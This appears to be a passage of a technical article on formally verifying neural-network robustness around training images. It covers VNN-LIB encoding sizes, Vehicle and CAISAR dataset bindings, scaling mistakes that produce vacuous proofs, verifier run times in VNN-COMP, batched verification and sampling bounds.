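This is what they mean by an "overfitted specification". An overfitted model matches its training data closely but does badly on new data. Similarly, balls around training images contain every training image by construction, but almost no new ones. The share of isolated points measures this failure directly, much as test error measures overfitting in a classifier.

Researchers have made progress in proving robustness at larger radii, but not at radii large enough to solve this problem. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains networks so that a verifier can prove them robust. The table shows its results at the radii that recent work uses. Certified accuracy is the share of held-out images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball.

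| Dataset | L∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 (0.008) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 (0.004) | 40.06% | 28.19% |

A different kind of network, which limits how quickly its outputs can change, reached 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even the radius of 0.3 on MNIST is well short of the 0.5294 needed to reach the test image of a 1. The radii for colour photographs are much smaller, and accuracy falls sharply as the radius grows. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that networks which a verifier can prove robust still lose a significant amount of ordinary accuracy.

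### A fair test with little coverage

Despite their criticism, Geng and colleagues called the balls a "fair and effective testbed" for robustness in 2024. A test doesn't have to define every valid input, because people can judge that an image, such as the picture of a pedestrian, and a barely altered copy need the same label without describing the data manifold.

The certified accuracies in the table are also better evidence about new inputs than the coverage of the training balls is, because Melis and colleagues centered their balls on held-out images, which are a sample of what the network might receive. If about 94% of those images have a ball in which the network is provably correct, roughly 94% of new digits from the same source should have one too. This is a statistical estimate for a population of digits and doesn't guarantee the network's answer for any particular new digit.

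Low coverage also doesn't mean the network makes mistakes outside the balls. At a radius of 0.1, the boxes around MNIST's training images contain practically none of the test images, yet Melis and colleagues' network classified 99.25% of the test images correctly. Robustness can also remain unproven inside the balls. Melis and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network that withstood a set of strong attacks on 98.97% of MNIST images at the same radius, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

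These replies are less reassuring if someone is attacking the system. High accuracy on unaltered digits is weak evidence of accuracy on the altered inputs around them, and in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with the two squares, attacks easily found mistakes between the training points. An engineer who has proved robustness only around the training images can't rule out similar mistakes around the digits that customers will write.

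## Why a large dataset cannot be written into a specification

A verifier needs a file that describes the balls around the training images before it can check them. The mathematical specification describes them in one line, starting with "for every i from 1 to n", but most verifiers don't accept that notation. They accept VNN-LIB, the standard text format for queries about whether some input in a region produces a forbidden output. Cordeiro and colleagues call it infeasible to put a training dataset directly into such a specification. How far this is true depends on the dataset and on what "infeasible" means.

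### A query line by line

VNN-LIB borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, an older language for logic solvers. The following query, in version 1.0 of the format, asks about network B, the steeper of the two-pixel networks in the first section:

```
; Input bounds
(assert (>= X_0 0.53))
(assert (<= X_0 0.57))
(assert (>= X_1 0.48))
(assert (<= X_1 0.52))
; Forbidden output
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

Lines that begin with a semicolon are comments. X_0 and X_1 are the two pixels, and Y_0 and Y_1 are the scores for "left" and "right". Each "assert" adds a condition, with the comparison sign written before the two things it compares. The first four conditions put the input inside the box of radius 0.02 around the image (0.55, 0.50). The last requires the score for "right" to be at least as high as the score for "left".

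The engineer gives the verifier the network in a separate file from the query. This file uses ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network's structure and trained weights so that different programs can load them. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes using ONNX for the network and SMT-LIB's notation for the property. The meaning of a query therefore depends partly on ONNX, which has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematics.

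The last condition in the query looks backwards, since the engineer wants "left" to win. But in version 1.0 the engineer can only ask whether some input meets all the conditions, so the query has to describe a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition P but violates the postcondition Q. "Unsatisfiable" then means that the claim is proved, and it is the right answer for network B.

Engineers have to negate Q by hand, and it is easy to make a mistake. For an image of a 7, Q requires the score for 7 to exceed the other nine scores. The negation is that at least one of those nine equals or exceeds the score for 7, so the engineer must join nine conditions with "or". If the engineer writes "and" instead, the verifier searches for an input on which all nine equal or exceed it. A result of "unsatisfiable" then shows only that 7 never has the lowest score or ties for the lowest.

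It is just as easy to copy a requirement without negating it. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise control network whose suggested acceleration should stay between −3 and 1. They write the output condition as the safe range, whereas a query in the competition describes a counterexample. If someone copied the safe range into a competition query, the verifier would find an input with a safe acceleration, which would count as a violation.

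### From one image to a whole dataset

In version 1.0, each variable stands for a single number, and the language has no loops and no way to name a condition for reuse. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its box needs 1,568 bounds, a lower and an upper one for each pixel. SMT-LIB also requires every variable to be declared, which adds 794 lines for the pixels and scores. The total agrees with Cordeiro and colleagues' estimate of "a couple of thousand lines" for a property that takes one line of mathematics.

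Their example has 792 inputs, but their Vehicle version of the same specification uses images of 28 by 28 pixels, which would give 784. Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for a competition benchmark that joins an image generator to an MNIST classifier, so the number may come from there.

At 1,568 bounds per image, the 60,000 training images in MNIST need 94,080,000 bounds. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, has 1,281,167 training images. Networks commonly take them at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image has 150,528 numbers and needs 301,056 bounds.

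Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that training sets contain from thousands to hundreds of millions of items, and some are now larger. LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web, had 5.85 billion entries at its release in 2022. The table's figures are based on about 30 bytes of text for each MNIST bound, about 33 for each of the others, whose variables have longer names, and one byte for each stored pixel value. The figures for LAION-5B are based on the assumption that its images have the same dimensions as ImageNet's.

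| Training set | Images | Bounds | Size as VNN-LIB text | Size as plain pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 94 million | 2.8 gigabytes | 47 megabytes |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 386 billion | 13 terabytes | 193 gigabytes |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 58 petabytes | 0.9 petabytes |

The text is roughly 60 to 66 times as large as the pixel values, because each one-byte value becomes two lines, one for each bound. Most pixels in MNIST are black, so their bounds can be shorter, and putting both bounds on one line saves some characters. Photographs normally come in compressed files, so the text is even larger relative to those files.

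Actual verification problems are much smaller. Ladner and colleagues count 3,008 specifications in the whole of this year's competition. The ImageNet benchmark has 18, some of which let only one pixel vary. The benchmark with the most specifications has 1,054. It concerns sentences, each of which a separate program first turns into 30 numbers. Its boxes need about 63,000 bounds in total, roughly a fifth of what one ImageNet photograph needs. The files become unmanageable only when there are many items and each item has many values.

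### One query per image, or one query for everything

An engineer can encode the balls in two ways. The usual method is a separate query for each image, which asks whether some x satisfies

‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε and class(f(x)) ≠ yᵢ.

The alternative is a single query that joins all of these conditions with "or":

(‖x − x₁‖ ≤ ε and class(f(x)) ≠ y₁) or … or (‖x − xₙ‖ ≤ ε and class(f(x)) ≠ yₙ).

This second query is unsatisfiable exactly when all the separate queries are, so it expresses the whole specification. Each ball must be paired with its own label. If the query listed all the balls in one condition and a single forbidden output in another, it would make sense only for images with the same label, and MNIST would need ten queries.

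The format's logic allows the combined query, so the barrier for a dataset of images is size. Demarchi and colleagues define a precondition as a union of bounded sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition has accepted an "or" over several boxes since before version 2.0 came out. One benchmark already pairs boxes with outputs in this way. It tests networks that predict where a database has stored a record, and each specification lists input intervals with the output interval allowed for each.

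The combined query contains the same 94 million bounds for MNIST, and processing it can add more. Many tools rewrite a query as a list of alternatives, none of which contains an "or". Each image has nine wrong labels, so its box appears in nine alternatives, and the full list for MNIST would contain about 847 million bounds.

Separate queries are also more informative, because they show which balls passed, and nobody has to load the whole dataset at once.

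When each image has its own query, no VNN-LIB file encodes the condition "for every image in the training set". That part of the specification exists only in the list of files. If 12 of the 60,000 files are missing, nothing in the other 59,988 shows it, and a report that every query was unsatisfiable would be accurate but would not prove the property for the dataset.

### Storing, parsing and reviewing the files

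If "infeasible" means that nobody could write and store the files, the claim is wrong for MNIST, where the files take up 2.8 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. It is doubtful even for ImageNet, where 13 terabytes of files would fit on a few hard disks and take about 36 hours to write at 100 megabytes per second. That would be wasteful but possible. For LAION-5B, the cost would be hard to justify.

Compression helps with storage. The specification text should compress very well because it is highly repetitive and contains no information beyond the images, the labels and ε. According to its documentation, *vnnlib*, a Python package that reads version 1.0 files, accepts three common compressed formats.

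Parsing, the step in which a program turns text into a structure it can use, is a harder limit for the combined query. If a parser needs 200 bytes of memory for each bound, MNIST would take about 19 gigabytes, less than any machine in this year's competition has. ImageNet would take 77 terabytes, about 300 times as much as the largest of those machines has. A query for one ImageNet photograph would need only 60 megabytes, so splitting the dataset into separate queries solves the memory problem. Better software would mostly save time. The developers of version 2.0 found their new parsers between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing verifiers.

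Compression and faster parsing don't help a person review the specification. At one bound per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading the bounds for MNIST would take 13 years, and reading those for ImageNet would take more than 50,000. The reader would also learn little, because the intervals don't show whether an image is a 7 until the reader turns them back into a picture, which amounts to looking at the dataset.

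People miss errors even in tiny specifications. Demarchi and colleagues' cruise control example has three inputs and one output. Their formula limits the acceleration to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives the range as −1 to 3.

The difficulty of reviewing a specification is the most serious of the three, because people need to judge whether the specification requires the right thing. They can do that for the five measurements of ACAS Xu, but not for 94 million pixel bounds.

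### Letting a script write the files

One objection is that nobody needs to write or read these files by hand, because a short script can loop over the images and print the bounds. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, already ask benchmark proposers to include a program that generates the queries from a random seed. For one traffic sign benchmark, the proposers picked three random images for each of three networks and generated one file per image at each of five radii, for a total of 45.

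A script can generate the bounds, which solves the problem of writing them and partly solves the problem of reviewing them, because 30 lines of Python are much easier to read than 94 million bounds. But the script then contains the real specification, since it determines which images are included, how large ε is, which label each image should have and how pixel values become network inputs. A proof about the generated files proves the intended property only if the script is correct, and the verifier does not check the script.

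Some mistakes in a script make every proof succeed. Suppose a dataset stores brightness from 0 to 255 and the network expects values from 0 to 1. The script should divide each value by 255, subtract and add ε = 0.1 to get the lower and upper bounds, and limit both bounds to the range from 0 to 1. If the programmer forgets the division, a pixel with brightness 200 gets a lower bound of 199.9 and an upper bound of 1. No number satisfies both, so the box is empty and the query is unsatisfiable whatever the network does. Every digit has some bright pixels, so the verifier would correctly return "unsatisfiable" 60,000 times, and the network would appear perfectly robust. A simple test that every box contains its own training image would catch this mistake.

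Other mistakes are easier to notice because they make proofs fail. Demarchi and colleagues allow a file to number an image's pixels in one sequence. They describe the order as row by row, but their formula goes column by column. In a 28 by 28 image, counting from 0, the pixel in row 2 and column 5 is number 61 by the description and number 142 by the formula. If a script followed the formula for a network that takes pixels row by row, it would flip every digit across the image's diagonal. The proofs for many digits would then fail, and the engineer would probably investigate.

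A script can also leave images out for good reasons that the query files don't record. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of a CIFAR-100 benchmark removed images that a simple method could already verify, to make the competition harder. They also kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof. Both choices are sensible for a competition, but they mean that the share of these queries a verifier proves does not estimate the network's robustness on CIFAR-100.

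Programmers have less reason to trust a one-off script that generates queries than a compiler, although nobody reads the files that either produces. A compiler translates from a language with an agreed meaning, while the script has no separate statement of what it should produce. Until recently, nobody could have formally proved any query generator correct. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 never defined exactly what a query means.

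### What version 2.0 changed

*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) circulated a draft of the new version in July 2025, and *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the final version in December. Roy and colleagues published the theoretical foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026. This version has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means, and they used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check both for consistency.

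The new version adds support for queries that involve several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and values from a network's hidden layers. An engineer can declare two copies of the same network, which global robustness requires, and mark them as identical so that the verifier can reuse its work. A query must also state its number type. Choosing "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding in the deployed network.

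For a digit classifier, a version 2.0 query might include these lines:

```
(declare-network digits
  (declare-input X float32 [28,28])
  (declare-output Y float32 [10]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.1))
```

The first three lines replace the 794 separate declarations. The last two restrict the top left pixel to values between 0 and 0.1, and the other pixels would need 1,566 similar bounds. A query can't refer to a whole row or image, because every use of X must name a single pixel. The size estimates for MNIST, ImageNet and LAION-5B therefore hardly change.

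Under the grammar, a query consists of a version number, at least one network declaration and any number of assertions. The grammar has no declaration for a dataset. The assertions are also "quantifier-free", so they can't contain "for all" or "there exists", and an engineer can't write "for every image in this file" in a query.

VNN-LIB lets a query refer to a network without containing it. The declaration gives only the types and dimensions of the network's inputs and outputs, and the engineer supplies the ONNX file when starting the verifier. The ImageNet network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and none of them appear in its queries. A specification format could refer to a dataset in the same way.

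An engineer could try to get around the omission by storing the images inside the ONNX file. The enlarged network would take an image's number and a small change as inputs, add the change to that image and classify the result. Some benchmark designers already move parts of a specification into the network. One group did so for electrical power systems because the conditions on those systems involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB couldn't express. For a dataset, the verifier would have to handle a network that switches between 60,000 stored images. Ladner and colleagues mention a benchmark whose proposers had to remove a much simpler switch because verifiers didn't support it or handled it awkwardly. The verified file would also differ from the deployed one, and Roy and colleagues object to merging networks before verification for this reason.

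VNN-LIB may lack this declaration by design, leaving datasets to higher-level tools. Roy and colleagues describe VNN-LIB as a common language into which these tools translate their specifications, and some of them, including Vehicle and the CAISAR platform, can already refer to a dataset by name.

Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. Every benchmark in the main part of this year's competition came in both versions, and Ladner and colleagues say the organisers want to move to 2.0 entirely next year. No later version seems to exist, as the newest parser on PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python* page in October 2026 was still for version 2.0. Roy and colleagues have received proposals for further extensions and name two of them, support for network derivatives and a standard format for proof certificates.

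## Referring to the dataset by name, and the cost of checking each ball

VNN-LIB cannot refer to a dataset, but an engineer can write the specification in a higher-level language that can and let a compiler produce the queries. The engineer writes a dataset binding, which declares a name and a type for the data, and the compiler reads the values from a file. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages with dataset bindings, Vehicle and CAISAR. A binding makes the specification short enough to read, but a verifier still has to check every ball, which can take years for a large dataset.

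### The MNIST specification in Vehicle

The specification in the Vehicle tutorial defines an image as a 28-by-28 grid of real numbers and a label as a whole number from 0 to 9. It then declares everything that will come from outside:

```
@network
classifier : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
trainingImages : Vector Image n

@dataset
trainingLabels : Vector Label n
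```

The first declaration gives only the network's type, a function from an image to ten scores. The radius is a parameter, so the engineer can change it for each run without editing the specification. The compiler infers n, the number of images, from the dataset files. Both datasets must have the same n, so the engineer can't pair the 60,000 training images with the 10,000 test labels.

In slightly simplified form, the requirement for one image is:

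```
robustAround image label = forall change .
  smallChange change and validImage (image - change)
    => advises (image - change) label
```

"smallChange" means that no pixel changes by more than epsilon, and "validImage" means that every pixel of the altered image lies between 0 and 1. The network "advises" a label if it scores that label higher than each of the other nine. "forall" covers infinitely many possible changes, so the requirement needs a verifier.

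One more line applies the requirement to the dataset:

```
robust = foreach i . robustAround (trainingImages ! i) (trainingLabels ! i)
```

Here "foreach" produces a list of n verdicts, one for each image. "forall" would produce a single verdict for the whole dataset. That is closer to the mathematical specification but much less useful, because one failure makes it false. Melis and colleagues' network had proofs for 98.53% of held-out MNIST images at a radius of 0.1. If the same share held for the training images, about 880 of them would lack a proof. With "forall", the engineer would learn only that the property had not been proved, whereas "foreach" would identify the 59,000 or so images that passed.

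### Nine queries for each image

To run the check, the engineer enters a command that names the specification, the network's ONNX file, the two dataset files, a value for epsilon and a verifier. The tutorial uses Marabou and sets epsilon to 0.005. MNIST pixels have 256 brightness levels, so this radius lets each pixel change by only one level.

The compiler inserts these values and negates the requirement. It creates a separate query for each of the nine wrong digits, and the image passes if all nine are unsatisfiable. The tutorial's output shows "9/9 queries complete" for each image. The whole training set produces 540,000 queries, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would produce about 1.28 billion. These totals depend on the verifier's input format, since a single VNN-LIB query can join the nine cases with "or".

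Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vehicle* that the compiler arranges the queries in a tree, whose branches record whether all or only some of them must succeed, and saves the tree to disk. The engineer normally never sees the queries, but they still spell out the bounds on every pixel, so the binding saves the reader time without reducing the disk space used.

This still improves on the one-off scripts in the previous section, because people now review the specification itself. Daggitt and colleagues also gave the language a formal definition and used the proof assistant Agda to prove that the translation into queries is sound. But the compiler is a Haskell program, so a programming error could make it differ from the translation they proved sound, and the definition assumes that networks compute with exact real numbers.

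Vehicle can also express specifications that its verifier cannot check. For example, an engineer can define a ball with the L2 distance, but Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so the compiler stops with an error that shows where the nonlinear condition came from.

### CAISAR and the current state of both tools

CAISAR's specification language derives from WhyML, an older language for verifying ordinary programs. Cordeiro and colleagues print a CAISAR example for MNIST next to a Vehicle version. In the CAISAR example, the engineer imports a module for reading CSV files, a common format for tables, and loads the dataset with a single command. The example also includes the radius (0.01) and the permitted ranges of pixel values and labels.

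The tools differ mainly in features other than the binding. CAISAR can pass one specification to all the leading verifiers and let several of them work together, while Vehicle supports far fewer. Vehicle's types can include sizes such as 28 by 28, so its compiler finds mismatched dimensions before verification starts. Because CAISAR's types can't include sizes, its example has a separate condition that the altered image has as many values as the original. Developers of both tools helped write this comparison, which dates from early 2025.

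Vehicle's developers have since concentrated on connecting it to proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof a person has written. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra to the existing export to Agda. They used each of the four to prove that a simulated car steered by a neural network never leaves the road, however long it drives.

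### Real-world quantities and network inputs

The car also illustrates a problem that a dataset binding can help with. Networks usually work best on rescaled numbers, so a requirement in metres or milligrams has to be translated before a verifier can check it. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues used the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking such requirements to their translated versions.

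The car's network receives two sensor readings, the current position x and the previous position y, both in metres from the centre of the road. Its output N is a change in sideways velocity. The proof that the car stays on the road requires N + 2x − y to be between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25. Before the readings reach the network, the program adds 4 to each and divides the result by 8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 metres into 0 to 1.

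If the rescaled readings are x₀ and x₁, the precondition requires both to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Since x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, the postcondition requires N + 16x₀ − 8x₁ to lie between 2.75 and 5.25. Vehicle does this conversion automatically and produces one query for each end of the range. A road engineer can judge the version in metres, but would have to reverse the conversion to understand the rescaled one.

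In Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, the network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Its five inputs are the drug's concentration, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification uses dataset bindings for the five means and five standard deviations that normalised the training data, and contains no training examples at all. It can therefore state its precondition in clinical units:

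| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0 to the safe limit |
| Temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

Like the ranges for ACAS Xu, this table defines which inputs count without using balls around data, because each input already has a meaning. The main property is that the current concentration plus the highest concentration the new dose can cause stays within the safe limit. A proof in Rocq extends this from one dose to any number of doses at regular intervals. Constants such as the patient's drug absorption rate are parameters, so the same specification works for different patients.

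The verifier, Marabou, still affected the wording because it can't handle strict inequalities. Negating "at most the limit" gives a strict inequality, "above the limit", so Sirman and colleagues required the total to stay strictly below the limit. For patients already within 1% of the limit, they required the dose to be almost zero. They trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them, so the study demonstrates a verification method but provides little evidence about dosing.

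### What a binding leaves open

A dataset binding fixes a name and a type, and many files fit both. The tutorial, for example, binds the name "trainingImages" to a file of two images, and the result is "2/2 verified". The specification would look the same for the full training set of 60,000 images, because the compiler infers n. An engineer could write 60,000 into the types, as the specification already does with the image size of 28 by 28, but would then have to edit the types for every smaller test.

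Files can also change after verification, so Vehicle stores a hash of every network and dataset file alongside the results. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. If someone retrains the network, the proof that Agda imported stops working, as Daggitt and colleagues intended. The hash also saves time, because Agda can confirm that the files are unchanged without running Marabou again. But it only establishes which file the engineer used, so it can't detect that the engineer chose the wrong one.

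The type of a label guarantees a number from 0 to 9 but not the correct one, so a 7 labelled as a 1 passes unnoticed. A label file shifted by one place would also pass the size check, but the engineer would probably notice because about nine in ten images would have the wrong label and their proofs would fail.

Scaling mistakes are more dangerous because they can make every proof succeed, as in the script that did not divide by 255. A common recipe for MNIST subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel and divides by 0.3081, so black becomes −0.42. If an engineer saves the images in this form and sets epsilon to 0.1, a black pixel can rise only to −0.32, but "validImage" requires every pixel to be at least 0. No altered image is valid, so all 60,000 images pass.

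A second property would catch this:

```
imagesValid = foreach i . validImage (trainingImages ! i)
```

It doesn't involve the network, so checking it needs no verifier. Sirman and colleagues include similar checks in their specification. For example, they check that two of the drug's constants differ, because a formula divides by their difference.

A safer approach is to keep the dataset in its original units and put the normalisation in the specification, as they did for the patients' measurements, so that epsilon refers to brightness. If an engineer instead applied a radius of 0.1 to the standardised values, and adjusted the valid range to match, the proofs would cover brightness changes of only about 0.03.

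Even this approach depends on people using the right names for the right quantities. The vancomycin specification has separate type names for raw and normalised inputs, but both stand for five real numbers, so the compiler treats them as interchangeable. The published version declares the clinical ranges as conditions on normalised inputs. This does no harm, because the property applies the ranges to the raw values and normalises those values before they reach the network. But the type checker would not have caught a harmful mix-up.

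### How long the checks take

The rules of VNN-COMP give a rough idea of how much time researchers consider reasonable for one ball. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the time limits of a benchmark's instances could total at most six hours. An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. For example, a benchmark could have 100 instances with a time limit of 3.6 minutes each.

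Checking the images one after another, at 3.6 minutes each, would take up to 150 days for the MNIST training set and up to 8.8 years for ImageNet. These are upper limits because many checks finish early. 150 machines could finish MNIST in a day, but the total computing time would be the same, and the checks would have to be repeated after retraining the network.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, did on five benchmarks that year.

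| Benchmark | Instances | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentences | 1,080 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small vision transformers | 200 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |

Unsolved instances take the longest because they use up their whole time limit. The 71 unsolved CIFAR-100 instances took almost two hours in total. At the same rate, unsolved instances alone would take about 20 days for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. This estimate is probably too high, since the benchmark's designers had removed the images that were easy to verify.

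Starting a verifier can take longer than solving an easy instance. Measured start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV, with α,β-CROWN at 6.0. In a benchmark of networks for MNIST and two sets of colour photographs, α,β-CROWN found most of its counterexamples in about 6.3 seconds, including start-up. Starting it separately for each of 60,000 images would take 100 hours, while the remaining 0.3 seconds per image would add up to five hours. Loading the network once and checking many images would avoid most of the start-up time, and Kaulen and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

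A fast verdict is useful only if it is correct. NNV returned 190 proofs for the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far more than any other tool. When the organisers rescored the results with a small allowance for rounding errors in counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and NNV's score for the benchmark fell from the highest to zero.

### Verifying several balls together

Verifiers usually check each ball separately, even though a network performs similar computations on similar images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* presents BaVerLy, a verifier that uses this similarity to check several balls at once. It is complete, meaning that with enough time it determines whether the network is robust in each ball.

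MNIST images are too far apart to verify several at once by drawing one large box around them. The paper measured the L∞ distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour and found a minimum of 0.33, with much larger distances for most images. This minimum is lower than the 0.5 that Geng and colleagues gave for images with the same label, but it is more than three times the usual radius of 0.1. A box around two such images contains many others that resemble neither.

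BaVerLy therefore combines the balls partway through the network. In an invented example, two images have two pixels each, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the balls around them have a radius of 0.05. A box that contains both balls lets each pixel range from 0.05 to 0.95. If the first layer adds the two pixels, the sum can range from 0.1 to 1.9. If the verifier instead processes each ball separately through that layer, the sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for both. Combining the balls after the layer then adds no extra possibilities, and the verifier has to analyse the rest of the network only once.

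The full procedure has four steps:

1. BaVerLy groups images for which the network activates similar sets of ReLU units.
2. It analyses each ball separately up to a chosen layer, then analyses the group together.
3. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust.
4. If it fails, the solver identifies one ball that may not be robust. BaVerLy checks that ball alone and continues with the rest of the group, using what it has already computed for both.

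Large groups save more work when they succeed, but they leave more ReLU units that could be either on or off. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of such units, so a badly chosen group can take longer to check than its members would separately. BaVerLy adjusts the group size based on which sizes have succeeded so far, and this adjustment alone made it 2.5 times as fast.

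On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one by one, and it cut the mean total time from 13 hours to 5. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the time from 24 hours to 6. These savings are useful, but they don't change the scale of the problem. If they carried over to the competition's time limits, which is far from certain, MNIST would take about 65 days instead of 150, and ImageNet would still take almost four years.

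### Reusing proofs from earlier inputs

BaVerLy shares work within a given set of images, while a method that Fischer and colleagues published in 2022 saves work for images that arrive later. Their method first verifies balls around several thousand training images one at a time and records the range of values each ball produces at an intermediate layer. It then merges and enlarges these ranges into templates, and an exact verifier proves that every point in a template leads to the same class.

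When a new ball arrives, the verifier analyses it only as far as that layer. If the resulting range fits inside a template, the ball is robust, because the template's proof already covers the remaining layers. Otherwise, the verifier analyses the remaining layers as usual. The new image can be far from every training image, as long as the network has made them similar by that layer.

The BaVerLy paper points out several drawbacks. Building the templates takes hours, which are wasted if later images don't fit them. The method also works only with incomplete verifiers, so some robust balls remain undecided, and a comparison of two networks may reflect how well the verifier handles each one.

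Retraining is another problem for stored proofs, because each template applies to only one network. Ugare and colleagues (2022) found a way to transfer proofs between approximate versions of the same network. This would help an engineer who compresses a verified network for a smaller device, but not one who trains a new network from scratch.

### The distribution of safe radii

The methods so far check whether the network is robust around each image at a single radius chosen in advance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, instead looked for each image's critical ε, the largest radius within which the network provably still gives the correct answer. The distribution of these values over many images shows what share of the images is robust at any given radius.

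They found each value with a variant of binary search. A proof at radius 0.02 also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at 0.02 rules out every larger one, so each result narrows the range. Their program tries several radii in parallel and stops any query that another result has made unnecessary. An ordinary binary search over 200 candidate radii takes about eight queries, so this method takes more computation per image than a single check. It saves time overall only if the distribution for a few images is representative of the rest.

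The evidence is encouraging for fully connected MNIST networks. Bosman and colleagues studied 12 that other researchers often use. For 11 of them, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a normal distribution. They found no statistically significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12.

A log-normal distribution has only two parameters, so a modest sample is enough to estimate the whole curve. Suppose the median critical radius is 0.02 and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5. Then about 92% of images are robust at a radius of 0.01, and about 3% at 0.05.

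The curve is least reliable for the weakest images, which matter most for safety. In the same example, it predicts that only about 1 image in 500,000 has a critical radius below 0.002. A few hundred measurements could fit the curve very well even if the true figure were 1 in 1,000. The pattern also failed for most of the adversarially trained networks, which an engineer concerned about robustness is likely to use. For CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

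Bosman and colleagues also found that an image's critical radius on one network usually correlates strongly with its critical radius on another, though less so for test images. After measuring one network, an engineer could start checking the next with the images that were most fragile on the first. But some images that are fragile on one network need a much larger change to be misclassified by another.

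### What a random sample supports

An engineer who only needs the share of balls that a verifier can prove doesn't have to assume any particular distribution. Let p be that share in the whole dataset and p̂ the share in a random sample of m balls. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2m). For m = 1,000, this is 0.043, so with 95% confidence the sample's share is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true share. At 3.6 minutes per ball, checking the sample takes at most 2.5 days instead of 150. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so 1,000 balls give the same precision for ImageNet, where the full check would take up to 8.8 years.

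The number of balls to check rises quickly with precision, and a margin of one point requires about 18,400, almost a third of MNIST. An exercise in the Vehicle tutorial suggests checking 500 images at several radii, which gives a margin of 6.1 points at each radius if the images are selected at random. The first 500 images in the file may not be a random selection.

Timeouts must be counted separately, because the network may or may not be robust in those balls. Suppose that out of 1,000 balls the verifier proves 850, finds counterexamples in 50 and runs out of time on 100. The sample's robust share is then between 85% and 95%. Adding the margin at both ends gives a range of 80.7% to 99.3% for the whole dataset, still with 95% confidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from the timeouts, so a longer time limit might help more than a larger sample.

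Sampling guarantees nothing about a ball that the verifier hasn't checked. Even if all 1,000 proofs succeed, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, so up to 180 of the 60,000 images in MNIST could still fail. The specification at the start of this section requires robustness around every image, and sampling saves almost no work in verifying that. If the network fails in exactly one of the 60,000 balls, an engineer has to check 57,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

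## Other ways to describe the inputs that count

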